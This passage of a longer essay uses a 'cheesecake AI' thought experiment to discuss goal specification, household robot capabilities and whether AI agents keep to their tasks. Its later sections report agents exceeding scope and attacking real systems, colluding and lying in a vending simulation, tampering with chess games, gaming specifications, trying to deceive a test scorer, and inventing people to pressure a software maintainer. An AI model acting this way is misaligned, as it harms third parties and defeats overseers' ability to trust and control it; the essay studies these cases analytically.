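Rob Bensinger replied that the AI may know this and not care. Understanding what people meant changes its behaviour only if its goal refers to what they meant. The cheesecake AI's goal refers to the judge's verdict, so it loses no points by ignoring the proposer's intentions, however well it understands them. Bensinger agreed that programmers would have solved the problem if they could make an AI care about their intentions. But they have to write its first goal while it is still too simple to understand them, and they can't ask the finished superintelligence what they should have written.

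Bensinger and Loosemore were imagining different machines. Bensinger's has a fixed goal and uses its growing knowledge of the world to pursue it. Loosemore's would use that knowledge both to interpret its goal and to check each plan against a huge number of background facts about what people want. The second design wouldn't rule out the first, and it isn't obviously safe. One critic suggested that it might do nothing because it found no plan that satisfied every constraint, or that it might give some constraints the wrong weight. Loosemore was right that stupidity is a poor explanation for how a superintelligence would go wrong. Bensinger gave a better explanation, and the cheesecake specification fits it closely.

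The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that the usual case for AI catastrophe uses "intelligence" in two senses. The orthogonality thesis is plausible if intelligence means skill at reaching whatever goal one has. But they say the claim that a superintelligence would escape human control depends on it having human-like general intelligence, which includes the ability to reflect on one's goals. A machine with that ability might decide that its goal was silly. The argument fails if neither sense makes both claims true.

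The mathematician Olle Häggström replied that the argument survives. A good reason to side with him is that a machine can think about its goal without having any reason to change it. Like Omohundro's chess robot, the cheesecake AI would judge any new goal by the one it already has, and a cheesecake is less likely to get made if the AI switches to curing diseases. Müller and Cannon could answer that people sometimes abandon a lifelong ambition after thinking about it. But people have many competing aims and can use some to criticise others, while an AI with a single goal would have no other aim to judge it by.

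A trivial goal is not evidence that an AI is weak, but achieving that goal doesn't prove that the AI is capable at other tasks.

### Strange intelligence

moonbatmemehack reasoned that a system able to make a cheesecake must be more than an intelligent rock. That is fair as a claim about agency, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the system is generally intelligent. Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe AI as "strange intelligence", which can combine superhuman ability at some tasks with failures that almost no human would make. An image classifier may recognise thousands of kinds of object and then mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. A self-driving car can find its way to city hall, but it couldn't make a legal chess move if someone held a board up to its camera.

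People expect abilities to occur together because, in humans, they do to some extent. Someone who solves difficult puzzles can usually also count the eggs in a box. Language models have scored above the human average on IQ tests, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that these scores are weak evidence of how the models would cope with a wide range of real situations. The tests may track broader abilities in humans, but no one has shown that they do so in machines.

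The same caution applies to failures, since a robot that can't tell a spoon from a fork may still be excellent at chemistry, just as people who fall for optical illusions are not generally stupid. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that a chess program is narrower than a person by almost any measure, but they see no sharp line between narrow and general intelligence. Even humans can reach their goals in only a small range of environments. For example, most of our plans would fail immediately on the seabed.

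A machine's success at chess, exams or conversation is a poor guide to whether it could make a cheesecake in somebody else's kitchen. The only way to find out is to look at what robots can do in kitchens.

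## What a robot needs in order to make a cheesecake

moonbatmemehack thought that a machine able to make a cheesecake must do more than tell a spoon from a fork. Whether that is true depends on how much of the work people have done beforehand. In the proposal they have done very little. Nobody measures the sugar or sets out the bowls, and the robot has only a kitchen, some money and a shop nearby.

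### From the shop to the plate

The robot first needs a plan. A classical planning program describes each action by its preconditions, which must be true before the robot can start, and its effects, which should be true once it has finished. A simplified plan for a baked cheesecake could look like this:

| Step | Preconditions | Effects | Hardest part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | The shop is open and has everything | The ingredients are in the kitchen | Finding things and replacing missing ones |
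| Find the tools | The robot can reach the cupboards | A bowl, a whisk and a tin are on the counter | Recognising objects |
| Make the base | The butter has melted and the tin is empty | Crumbs line the tin | Pressing evenly |
| Mix the filling | The cream cheese is soft and the bowl is clean | The filling is smooth, with no shell in it | Cracking eggs |
| Fill the tin | The base is firm | The tin is full | Pouring and scraping |
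| Bake | The oven is hot | The filling has set | Knowing when to stop |
| Chill | The cake has cooled and the fridge has room | The cake is firm | Leaving enough time |
| Serve | The judge is there | The judge has eaten some and given a verdict | Dealing with a person |

The program can find this order by working backwards from the goal. The judge can't have a proper slice until the cake is firm, which takes several hours in the fridge. In many recipes, the cake chills overnight, so a robot that has to finish within a day can't put off its shopping.

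This kind of planning works badly in a kitchen if the robot can't see what it is doing. The program is written as if each action worked, so it may record the cream cheese as soft and carry on when the middle is still cold, and the filling comes out lumpy. Somebody also has to write down every precondition in advance, and it is easy to forget one, such as having enough battery charge to finish baking the cake and take it out of the oven.

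To pick up a spoon, a robot has to recognise it and know where it is and which way it is turned. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, the roboticist Ken Goldberg explains that an object's position takes three numbers and its orientation three more. A hand with fingers brings the total to about 20, and the number of possible combinations grows exponentially. If each of the 20 numbers could take only ten values, the hand would have 10^20 possible positions at any moment, compared with about 20,000 options for the next word of an English sentence. Goldberg thinks this helps to explain why language models have advanced faster than robots. Robots also have less to learn from, because the many cooking videos on the internet don't include the control signals a robot would need to copy the cook.

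Some things in a kitchen are harder to locate than a spoon. Many depth cameras measure distance from the light a surface reflects, but a glass bowl lets much of the light through. A bag of flour changes shape when the robot grips it, so the six numbers that give a rigid object's position and orientation no longer describe it well.

The robot's own hand can also block its view. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports experiments in which GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose model, controlled eight robot set-ups without any training for those robots. When the model tried to put a flower in a vase with a one-armed robot, the gripper held the flower above the vase in a way that kept the opening out of the wrist camera's view, and the attempt failed. With a two-armed robot, the model moved the free arm until that arm's camera had a view into the vase, then put the flower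 in. A robot cracking an egg over a bowl would have a similar problem.

GPT-6 Astra's success at handling objects depended mostly on the object. It picked up rigid objects and put them down in 17 of 18 trials. It folded cloth in 2 of 4 trials on one of the robots, and failed all 11 attempts to insert a plug across three robots. It succeeded in 9 of 23 trials that involved finding its way around and searching for things. There were few trials, but the results suggest that a carton of cream cheese would be much easier for it to handle than a springform tin, whose base has to sit in a narrow groove before the clasp will close.

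Handling eggs and batter takes other skills. The robot has to hit an egg hard enough to crack the shell without crushing it, then pull the halves apart and notice any bits of shell that fall in. Batter flows differently depending on how thick it is, and some always stays in the bowl. The robot also has to keep the full tin level all the way into a hot oven.

Then the robot has to decide when the cake is done. Cooks often take a cheesecake out when the edge has set but the centre still wobbles, so a robot would have to nudge the tin and watch the surface, or use a thermometer. GPT-6 Astra was often poor at checking this kind of result. In one simulated task, it moved four eggs from a basket into a holder and reported that they were in place, but the attempt was scored as a failure with partial credit. In another, it concluded that a mug was hanging on a peg because the handle overlapped the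 peg in the camera image, but the mug ended up on the table.

### Serving the judge

After making the cake, the robot has to get a person to accept it. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could run a similar errand in a real building. Each model controlled a small wheeled robot with no arms, so that the results wouldn't depend on skill at handling objects. The tasks included finding a delivery near the door, identifying the package that contained butter, taking the butter to someone, and waiting until that person had picked it up.

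The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40% of the tasks on average. Three people who steered the robot with the same tools, without having seen the building's layout, averaged 95%. The models could sometimes do the practical reasoning. For example, Grok 4 identified the butter in four of five attempts from a bag marked "keep refrigerated".

The models did worst at paying attention to people. When the user had moved away from the spot marked on the map, no model noticed and asked where the user had gone. They waited for the user to confirm the pick-up in only 10% of attempts, compared with 67% for the human operators. Grok 4 once announced that the butter had arrived and drove back to its charger six seconds later. A robot that delivered a cheesecake this way would leave before the judge had tasted it.

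The 40% figure comes from only five attempts per model at each task, and it is out of date because developers have released much stronger models since October 2025. But the test does show why a robot that cooks well might still fail at the cheesecake task, since it also has to find the judge and wait for an answer.

### BakeBot

An early attempt at much of this work was BakeBot, a robot developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and described in 2013. Bollini, Tellex and colleagues, in *Interpreting and Executing Recipes with a Cooking Robot*, wanted a machine that could download a recipe and follow it. They used a PR2, a research robot with two arms, and bolted a spatula to one of them. BakeBot worked like this:

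1. A language program read the recipe one sentence at a time and turned it into basic actions. "Add sugar and beat to a cream" became "pour the sugar into the bowl" and "mix".
2. A planner broke each action into smaller movements, using preconditions and effects like those in the table above.
3. The robot carried out the movements. If one failed, it estimated the state of the kitchen and planned again.
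4. If the recipe called for something the robot couldn't do, such as chopping walnuts, it asked a person for help aloud.

BakeBot attempted one biscuit recipe 27 times and completed it 16 times, or 59%. A run took 142 minutes on average. Mixing the ingredients took 27 minutes, and putting something in the oven took about 18.

These results make BakeBot look more independent than it was. When its fingers slipped off the oven door, for example, people corrected the problem and let the run continue. They ended a run only for serious failures, such as a spilled ingredient or batter on the floor. BakeBot was also much worse at reading recipes than at following this one. On 15 recipes that it hadn't learned from, it produced exactly the right actions for 49% of the sentences, and it got only four of the recipes entirely right.

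People had also measured the ingredients and set them out in bowls at known places. To measure how much this helped, the team studied a record of somebody making brownies. The preparation made 67% of that person's actions unnecessary. BakeBot could do 79% of the rest, or only about a quarter of the whole job. The actions it still couldn't do were greasing the baking sheet and cracking eggs.

Many of BakeBot's mistakes came from poor perception. When the flour was piled too high in a bowl, it tried to grip the flour instead of the rim. It sometimes reached for the ball of batter instead of the mixing bowl. It stirred in a fixed series of movements and couldn't tell whether the batter was mixed. It also ignored warnings not to overbake, because nobody had a way to detect the colour of biscuits through an oven door.

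### How small failures add up

Bollini and colleagues concluded that even a low rate of failure in each part made BakeBot unreliable, because the recipe took so many steps. If every step has to work, and each one succeeds independently with the same probability, then:

chance of finishing = (chance that one step works)^(number of steps)

Suppose a cheesecake takes 40 steps. A robot that gets each step right 98% of the time finishes about 45% of its cakes. At 99.5% per step, it finishes about 82%. To finish 90%, it needs about 99.7% per step, or roughly one failure in 380 steps.

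The biscuits took about ten of BakeBot's basic actions, and it finished 16 runs out of 27. By the same formula, that implies a success rate of roughly 95% per action, even with people fixing the minor problems. At that rate, it would finish a 40-action recipe only about 12% of the time.

A robot that can recover from mistakes does much better. Suppose it notices a certain share of its failures and can undo them, and that it then gets one more try:

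chance that a step works in the end = p + (1 − p) × r × p

Here p is the chance that an attempt works, and r is the share of failures the robot can notice and undo. The table gives the chance of finishing all 40 steps.

| Chance that an attempt works | No recovery | Recovers from half of its failures | Recovers from nine in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.5% | 10% | 46% |
| 98% | 45% | 66% | 91% |
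| 99.5% | 82% | 90% | 98% |

Noticing and recovering from mistakes can help a robot as much as dexterity does. A clumsy robot that fails one attempt in ten but usually recovers does about as well as a skilful one that fails one in 50 and never recovers.

Experiments support this, though recovery is hard to teach. Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, found that a single failed grasp ended many of their robot's attempts at simulated housework. The robot had learned from human demonstrations, which contained almost no recoveries. When the team added examples of recovery to a system trained to turn on a radio, its success rate rose from about 50% to between 60% and 75%. A similar experiment with a coffee station gave a higher average score, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The team dropped the approach because writing recoveries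 for each new task took too long, and the main system closed most of the gap with longer training.

GPT-6 Astra can recover from some mistakes without special training. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* allowed the model up to ten times the usual number of steps on RoboDojo, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. Its success rate roughly tripled, to 81.9%, because it could detect a failed action and try something else.

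More attempts help only if the robot can undo the damage. In one of these tasks, a cup tipped over and spilled liquid onto the table. The model set the cup upright and went on pouring, but it couldn't recover what had spilled. An overbaked cheesecake can't be fixed either. Extra attempts are also harder to make on real robots than in simulation. One robot hand stalled during repeated grasps and reached 62 °C, a limit the model had set for itself, which interrupted the attempt.

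The cheesecake AI can recover from a ruined cake by buying more ingredients and starting again. If each cake has a 45% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 69% with two cakes and about 83% with three. This assumes the robot has enough time and money and recognises a bad cake. It also assumes the failures are independent, which they often aren't. A robot that can't work the oven door will probably ruin the second cake in the same way as the first.

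### Household robots in 2025 and 2026

The BEHAVIOR Challenge, an annual contest, comes close to testing what a cheesecake robot needs. A simulated two-armed robot on wheels has to do complete household tasks, including some that involve pouring, slicing and cooking. The 2026 contest had 100 tasks in seven settings, and entrants could train their systems on 20,000 demonstrations in which people steered the robot remotely. According to *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025), which describes the previous year's winning entry, the 50 tasks in that contest took 6.6 minutes on average, and the longest averaged 14 minutes.

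*WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner of the BEHAVIOR Challenge fully completed 12.4% of its attempts in the official private test in 2025 and 48.2% in 2026, even though the later contest had twice as many tasks and a stricter time limit. The contest ranks entries by Q-score, which the BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard* defines as the share of a task's sub-goals that the robot achieves. The 2026 winner's Q-score was 0.683. Q-score is a generous measure of cooking, because a robot that does everything except turn on the oven could still get most of the credit.

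He and colleagues came second, with 41.2%. On the 50 tasks the two contests shared, their system completed 38.1% of its attempts at the public test cases, compared with 11.2% for the 2025 winner. They also published results for each task. The table shows some of the kitchen tasks, with 30 attempts at each.

| Task | Completed attempts out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Make microwave popcorn | 29 |
| Cook hot dogs | 26 |
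| Cook a frozen pie | 22 |
| Cook broccolini | 15 |
| Chop an onion | 14 |
| Halve an egg | 10 |
| Cook cabbage | 9 |
| Cook bacon | 5 |
| Set up a coffee station | 1 |

The frozen pie task is the closest of these to making a cheesecake, but the pie was already made. The robot also had 200 demonstrations of every task in the table, so these results don't show how well it would handle a new recipe.

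The robot needs to remember what has already happened. A closed oven looks the same whether or not there is a cake inside, but the robot should act differently in each case. He and colleagues therefore gave their system two earlier camera views and a separate program that estimated how far the task had progressed. In an earlier version of the system, replacing a simple clock with these estimates raised the success rate from 25.2% to 26.9%.

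Their system was also inconsistent. They tried many configurations, and at least one attempt succeeded for 79.5% of the individual test cases. Some successes were presumably lucky, but the gap between 79.5% and about 41% suggests the robot could do many tasks that it couldn't do reliably.

The success rates teams report for their own systems can be too optimistic. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reports a 45.4% success rate for a system called A²-MEAS on the public test cases. The entry listed under that name completed 32.0% in the official private test.

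General-purpose models have also begun to do housework in simulation. Larchenko and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra for 14 tasks on which their own trained system did badly. The model averaged a Q-score of 0.639, compared with 0.108 for the trained system. The comparison is biased towards GPT-6 Astra, because the team mostly chose tasks on which it had already done better. It had also practised each task in a simulator that let it save a scene and try again.

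The model was far too slow for a real kitchen. An attempt took a median of 38 minutes, about 17 times longer than the events would take in real time, and cost tens of dollars. The simulation also paused while the model was thinking, whereas a real pan of melting butter would keep heating. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reports that the same model, running on a real humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, succeeded in two of three trials of picking something up and dropping it somewhere else. A single trial took over an hour, and the model spent about 90% of each run thinking.

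Other robots are faster, but Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, estimates that they are still typically 3 to 10 times slower than people. It considers speed a lesser problem, since a household robot can work while its owner is out. The bigger problem is that most demonstrations show robots trained for particular tasks in particular places, and few show that the skill carries over to new ones. A video of a robot making a cheesecake in its developers' kitchen would be weak evidence that it could make one in somebody else's.

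By late 2026, robots could do many of the separate steps, but nothing in these results suggests that one could reliably make a cheesecake from scratch in an unfamiliar kitchen. moonbatmemehack was right about how demanding the task is in the setting the proposal describes.

### The same dessert with hardly any of the skills

Factories have made cheesecakes for decades without any of this. On a typical production line, a nozzle puts the same weight of filling into each identical tin, and a conveyor carries the tins through an oven at a fixed speed. The line doesn't have to recognise a tin, because each one arrives in the same place. It also doesn't have to tell a spoon from a fork, because engineers designed a process that uses neither.

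A food printer is a smaller example. In 2023, engineers at Columbia University used one to make a cheesecake from seven ingredients. The printer deposited the ingredients in layers, following the engineers' design. It didn't buy or look for the ingredients, or check whether the judge was in the room.

In all of these cases, either the machine must recognise, plan and check while it makes the cake, or people must do that work beforehand.

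| Part of the work | Robot in an unfamiliar kitchen | BakeBot | Food printer | Factory line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting the ingredients ready | The robot | People measure them and set them out | People load them | Suppliers and staff |
| Planning | The robot | The robot, from a recipe | People design the layers | Engineers |
| Handling | Hands or grippers | Arms, with people fixing small failures | A nozzle | Valves and conveyors |
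| Deciding when it is done | The robot | The recipe's baking time | People choose the settings | Engineers, with staff checking |

The ability a machine needs therefore depends much more on how controlled its setting is than on the dish. Making popcorn in a stranger's flat could require more ability from a robot than making ten thousand cheesecakes in a factory. A factory line makes better cheesecakes than BakeBot could have, and makes more in an hour than BakeBot could have made in a month, but the line's nozzle would do nothing useful in a family kitchen.

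This also limits the proposer's argument, because a finished cheesecake is evidence of a capable machine only if we know what people did first.

### General models in single-purpose robots

People could once reasonably assume that a machine with one job could do only that job. BakeBot's language program learned from 45 recipes and could use what it learned only to choose among actions such as pouring, mixing and baking, so it could not have written a letter.

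Many robots now start from a much more general system. Sharrock and colleagues describe a common design that both Google DeepMind and the robot company Figure use. A language model plans, reasons and interacts with people, while a second model, a vision-language-action model, turns camera images and instructions into movements. For a cheesecake, the first might select adding the eggs as the next step, and the second would move the robot's fingers.

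The second model often starts as a general one too. π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, is a widely used example, and both leading entries in the 2025 household contest built on it. Its developers combined a model already trained on images and text with a smaller part that produces arm movements. Epoch AI finds that "foundation models", which developers train on large, varied datasets and then adapt to particular tasks, have become the default for robots that handle objects.

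Adapting a general model to one job can make it narrow, but doesn't always. Larchenko and colleagues started from π0.5, but their version takes a learned code for each of the 100 tasks instead of written instructions. They also removed all but 256 of the 257,152 entries in the model's vocabulary table. The resulting model could do housework in the simulator but could no longer hold a conversation, so it was narrow even though it came from a general model.

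GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, controlled the robots without any changes to the model itself. It studied demonstrations or practised, kept notes, and wrote short programs to direct the arms. The model that moved a pan in the simulator could also have written software or answered questions about tax law, because it kept all its other abilities.

Companies have reasons to choose either kind. In 2025, Figure used a fairly small language model, which reacts faster and was good enough for jobs such as unloading a dishwasher. Sharrock and colleagues expect the planning model to matter more as robots get better at moving. In their results, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 40% and Gemini ER 1.5, a version Google had trained specially for robots, scored 27%. That is also some reason to prefer a general model, though with so few attempts the difference could easily be chance.

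A robot's job is a poor guide to what the system inside it can do. Two robots could make identical cheesecakes in identical kitchens even if one runs a model that has lost everything except its kitchen skills and the other runs a model that could also manage the owner's business. An owner who only watched them bake might never find out which was which.

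## Whether today's agents keep to the task they are given

A kitchen robot that runs on a general model might be able to manage its owner's business in addition to baking. The best evidence on whether such a system would stick to baking comes from software agents, language models that can use tools and take many steps without a person approving each one. Since 2025, companies and researchers have given these agents limited jobs and recorded what they did.

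### Running a vending machine

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a 2025 trial in which the AI company let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small automated shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic ran the trial with Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation firm. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes some of the model's instructions. The model had to make a profit, would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero, and was not to order much more stock than the shop could hold. It could search the web, keep notes and talk to customers over the office chat system.

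The model lost nearly 20% of the shop's value, according to Ground News' *Here's What Happened when AI Was Put in Charge*. It invented a supplier and sold goods for less than they cost. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) adds that customers exploited its discounts. A system focused on profit would have avoided all these mistakes, so they look like failures of competence, like those of the Butter-Bench robots that didn't wait for anyone to take the butter. A second phase went better, but it combined a newer model with new instructions, tools and roles, so nobody can tell which change helped.

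Andon Labs also built a simulated version, Vending-Bench. According to Epoch AI, an agent in the second edition runs a vending business for a simulated year. Its tasks include ordering stock, setting prices and negotiating with suppliers who may be hostile. The main score is the average of five runs.

In a July 2026 test, three models ran competing simulated vending machines and could email each other under pseudonyms. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that the models began to coordinate prices. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements and lied to suppliers.

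The vending models cheated even though very little was at stake, which is evidence against expecting an agent to behave well because its job is unimportant. But their job was to make money, and another dollar always counted. moonbatmemehack's cheesecake AI gains nothing from a second cake, and the vending results don't test whether that limit would make it safe, as the proposal supposed.

### Knowing when to stop

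In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether language models keep to goals that call for "enough" and no more. In one task, a model had to keep a level near 100 while it randomly rose and fell. At each step, the model chose how much to add and earned one point per unit added. If the level was more than ten units from the target, the model lost ten points for every unit of the gap. A model keeping to the goal would top up the level when it was low and otherwise add nothing.

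The researchers gave the task to two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, for ten trials of 100 steps each. Both largely succeeded. This task is the closest of theirs to "make one cheesecake, then stop", and the result supports the proposer.

The models did much worse when they had to manage two independent levels. They often began well and then drove one level far past its target. In one trial, GPT-4o mini kept increasing the amount it added until it was adding 325 units at a time and the level was almost 11,000 above its target. At that point, a step gained 325 points and lost about 110,000.

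Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare this to a "runaway optimiser", an AI that pursues one quantity at the expense of everything else. But they also note that nobody could exploit these tasks without losing points. GPT-4o mini was therefore failing at its goal, whereas the anonymous critic worried about an AI that succeeds by terrible means. *BioBlue* suggests that the models may have copied the pattern of their own recent actions. Some failures appeared only after dozens of sensible steps, so a short trial would have missed them. The paper's February 2026 revision still covers only these two models, which are now far behind the best ones.

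*Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) comes closer to the critic's worry. It studies reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Here the reward was the relief of a drive, similar to hunger:

total reward = drive at the start − drive at the end

If the drive starts at 8 and can't fall below 0, the agent can never collect more than 8 points, so it has no reason to seek relief forever. Even so, a standard learner exploited the signal on several tasks, satisfying the drive without doing what the signal was meant to encourage. Limiting the reward didn't make doing the task the easiest way to earn it. A cheesecake AI that flatters the judge would be taking the same kind of shortcut.

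### Winning one game of chess

Winning a game of chess is also a bounded goal with nothing at stake, since an agent that has won can't win any further. In 2025, Palisade Research put language models in a losing position against Stockfish, a very strong chess program. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) reports that "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they act, tampered with the game in a substantial fraction of the trials. These included OpenAI's o1-preview and o3 and DeepSeek's R1. Two models without this kind of reasoning, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tampered only after the researchers hinted that normal play would fail.

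One objection to Omohundro's chess robot was that a chess program can't do anything except make chess moves. Palisade's models could do more, because they had access to the computer that held the game. But they had almost no chance of winning honestly, so the result doesn't show what they would have done against a beginner.

Later models have the same tendency. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested models from all the leading AI companies for specification gaming, or following a task's literal instructions while defeating its purpose. Training models to reason through reinforcement learning increased this behavior substantially, and models that put more effort into reasoning did it more often. Standard countermeasures applied while the model was running didn't fully eliminate it. In most test settings, however, at least one model rarely gamed the task,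 which suggests that a model can be capable without doing so.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a target program using one specified weakness and was told that any other approach would fail. Some of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers.

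The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised board, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

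METR concluded that the agents seemed to be looking for information about how the test's automatic scorer worked, more than for answers to steal. Many of the agents had impossible tasks. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its targets can't be broken in the specified way, so an agent given one of these could pass only by deceiving the scorer.

The agents had already found a way to work out the answers, but they didn't use it because they believed the scorer would read the record of their work and reject any answer obtained improperly. They attacked another company partly to get past this check, but OpenAI hadn't switched it on, so they could have had a perfect score days earlier.

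Each agent's goal, passing a single exercise, was about as modest as a cheesecake. As in the cheesecake proposal, success meant a favourable verdict, so the agents targeted the judge. This is the best real example so far of the critic's claim that a small goal doesn't limit the means.

The agents' behaviour doesn't fit the theory of instrumental goals perfectly. Some risked failing their own task to gather information for the others, which would be strange for a system that cares only about its own score. METR found that they recognised the attack was out of scope but joined because they thought it would be useful to the group and were inclined to help their "peers". An OpenAI researcher noted that the company had trained agents to collaborate in some situations. Over 90% of the 533 agents already on the board quickly joined in, so limiting each agent's goal did little to limit the group.

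METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely on AI agents to read most of the records. They warn that these agents made mistakes and may have interpreted the records too charitably. The broad facts are probably reliable, but claims about motive are less certain.

### AISI's 122 runs

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident later that month. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise by agents based on seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. The breakdown by model follows from AISI's figures:

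| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the volunteer who reviewed it. The volunteer refused. AISI found no evidence that any of the 19 actions caused real harm.

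More than nine in ten runs stayed within bounds, and five of the seven models never overstepped. The 21% for Mythos 5 may also be too high an estimate of how often it would overstep on its own, because most of the actions stemmed from one agent's long campaign, and later agents found and reused what it had left behind.

AISI had made overstepping easier by giving the agents open internet access and switching off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests. OpenAI says the instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as off limits. But AISI hadn't specifically told the agents not to exploit the open internet or manipulate people, because it hadn't been clear that such instructions were necessary. moonbatmemehack's specification has a similar gap, since it penalises only one kind of legal violation.

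The exercise was also hard, and in a number of runs an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed without leaving the permitted area. AISI thinks that near-impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules. But this can't be the whole explanation, because in some runs the agent overstepped even though it had what it needed to solve the task properly.

Milder cheating was much more widespread. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports an earlier AISI finding that every model it tested tried to cheat on its hacking exercises at least sometimes. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 12.6%. AISI counted any out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action taken to reach the goal as cheating, so the finding covers many acts less serious than targeting a stranger.

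### Confusion or overreach

An agent can stray from its task because it has misunderstood something, as the shopkeeper did when it invented a supplier, or because going beyond the task helps it succeed. Better information should fix a misunderstanding, but an agent that oversteps in order to succeed may continue after someone corrects it.

Anthropic used this difference to examine incidents in which its own models had attacked real systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but an error had left the connection open. Anthropic first explained the attacks as confusion, because the models kept writing that everything they could reach was simulated. It changed its mind after rerunning parts of the incidents and giving the models different evidence.

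During an exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. The model knew the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. This looks mostly like confusion, although the model was also careless not to check.

Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. It wrote repeatedly that it was in a simulation. Stronger evidence to the contrary made little difference to its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Other copies of the model, shown the same evidence without the rest of the task, were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. So Mythos 5 seems to have believed what allowed it to continue, which Anthropic calls "biased reasoning". Correcting the agent's beliefs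 will not reliably stop this kind of overreach, because the task distorts those beliefs.

Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had a goal beyond the exercise, and some of the models tried to stop the task. The company considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks the model to attack anything. Anthropic is judging its own products here, but it has agreed to an independent investigation by METR.

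In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were willing to about 30% of the time. Changes to a model can evidently make a large difference to this rate, even when the task stays the same.

### How well GPT-6 Astra stays in scope

OpenAI built a test based on the Hugging Face incident to see whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would exceed its permitted scope. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards OpenAI normally adds, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, while its successor, GPT-6 Astra, never did.

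Independent tests were less favourable. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the security company Socket, cites outside evaluations, described in OpenAI's own documentation for the model, in which Astra created fake identities and attempted simulated attacks on people who maintain software that others rely on. Socket thinks the findings undercut OpenAI's description of the model as far better behaved.

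A model can behave well in one test and badly in another, so the 0% is weak evidence of what Astra would do elsewhere. OpenAI also acknowledges that evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise when it is being tested, limits what the company's results show.

### Easy tasks

Most of the worst cases come from hard hacking exercises, several of them impossible, and often with safeguards switched off. moonbatmemehack's proposal involved an easy task. Baking a cheesecake is hard for a real robot, but the proposal assumed an AI that could do it quickly and reliably without cheating.

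In a simulation of more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, OpenAI flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour roughly half as often as Sol. OpenAI also found that, in tests with realistic office settings, Astra was less likely to make unauthorised transactions or get around controls.

But a comparison between two models doesn't show whether either behaves better on easy tasks than on hard ones. Comparing these results with Sol's 48% on difficult and impossible tasks wouldn't show this either, because coding tasks offer fewer opportunities for an attack than hacking exercises do, and OpenAI counted different things in the two tests.

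A better experiment would use the same model, tools and instructions in every run, and vary only the difficulty of the task and how much depends on it. In the easy version, the nearest shop has cream cheese. In the hard version, the shops have run out, but the office fridge contains some labelled with another person's name. In half the runs the cake is for a tea break, and in the other half it will decide a bakery's largest contract. The fridge is equally easy to open in every run, and the instructions always say that other people's food is off limits, so unclear rules couldn't explain why an agent took it.

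The people in the cheesecake thread would presumably expect different results:

| View | Easy, little at stake | Easy, a lot at stake | Hard, little at stake | Hard, a lot at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A minor goal makes an AI harmless (Manfred) | Almost no theft | Theft possible | Almost no theft | Theft possible |
| Honest baking is the best plan (moonbatmemehack) | Almost no theft | Almost no theft | Theft possible | Theft possible |
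| A small goal doesn't limit the means (the critic) | Theft possible | Theft possible | Theft likely | Theft likely |

The chess games and the Hugging Face attack resemble the third column of results, and they count against Manfred. The first column matters most to the proposer, and it would take many runs to fill in. If an agent steals with probability p on each run, then:

chance of seeing no theft in n runs = (1 − p)^n

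An agent that steals in 1% of runs has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 runs without a theft. So 300 runs without a theft would be good evidence that the rate is below 1%, but equally good evidence that it is below 0.1% would take about 3,000.

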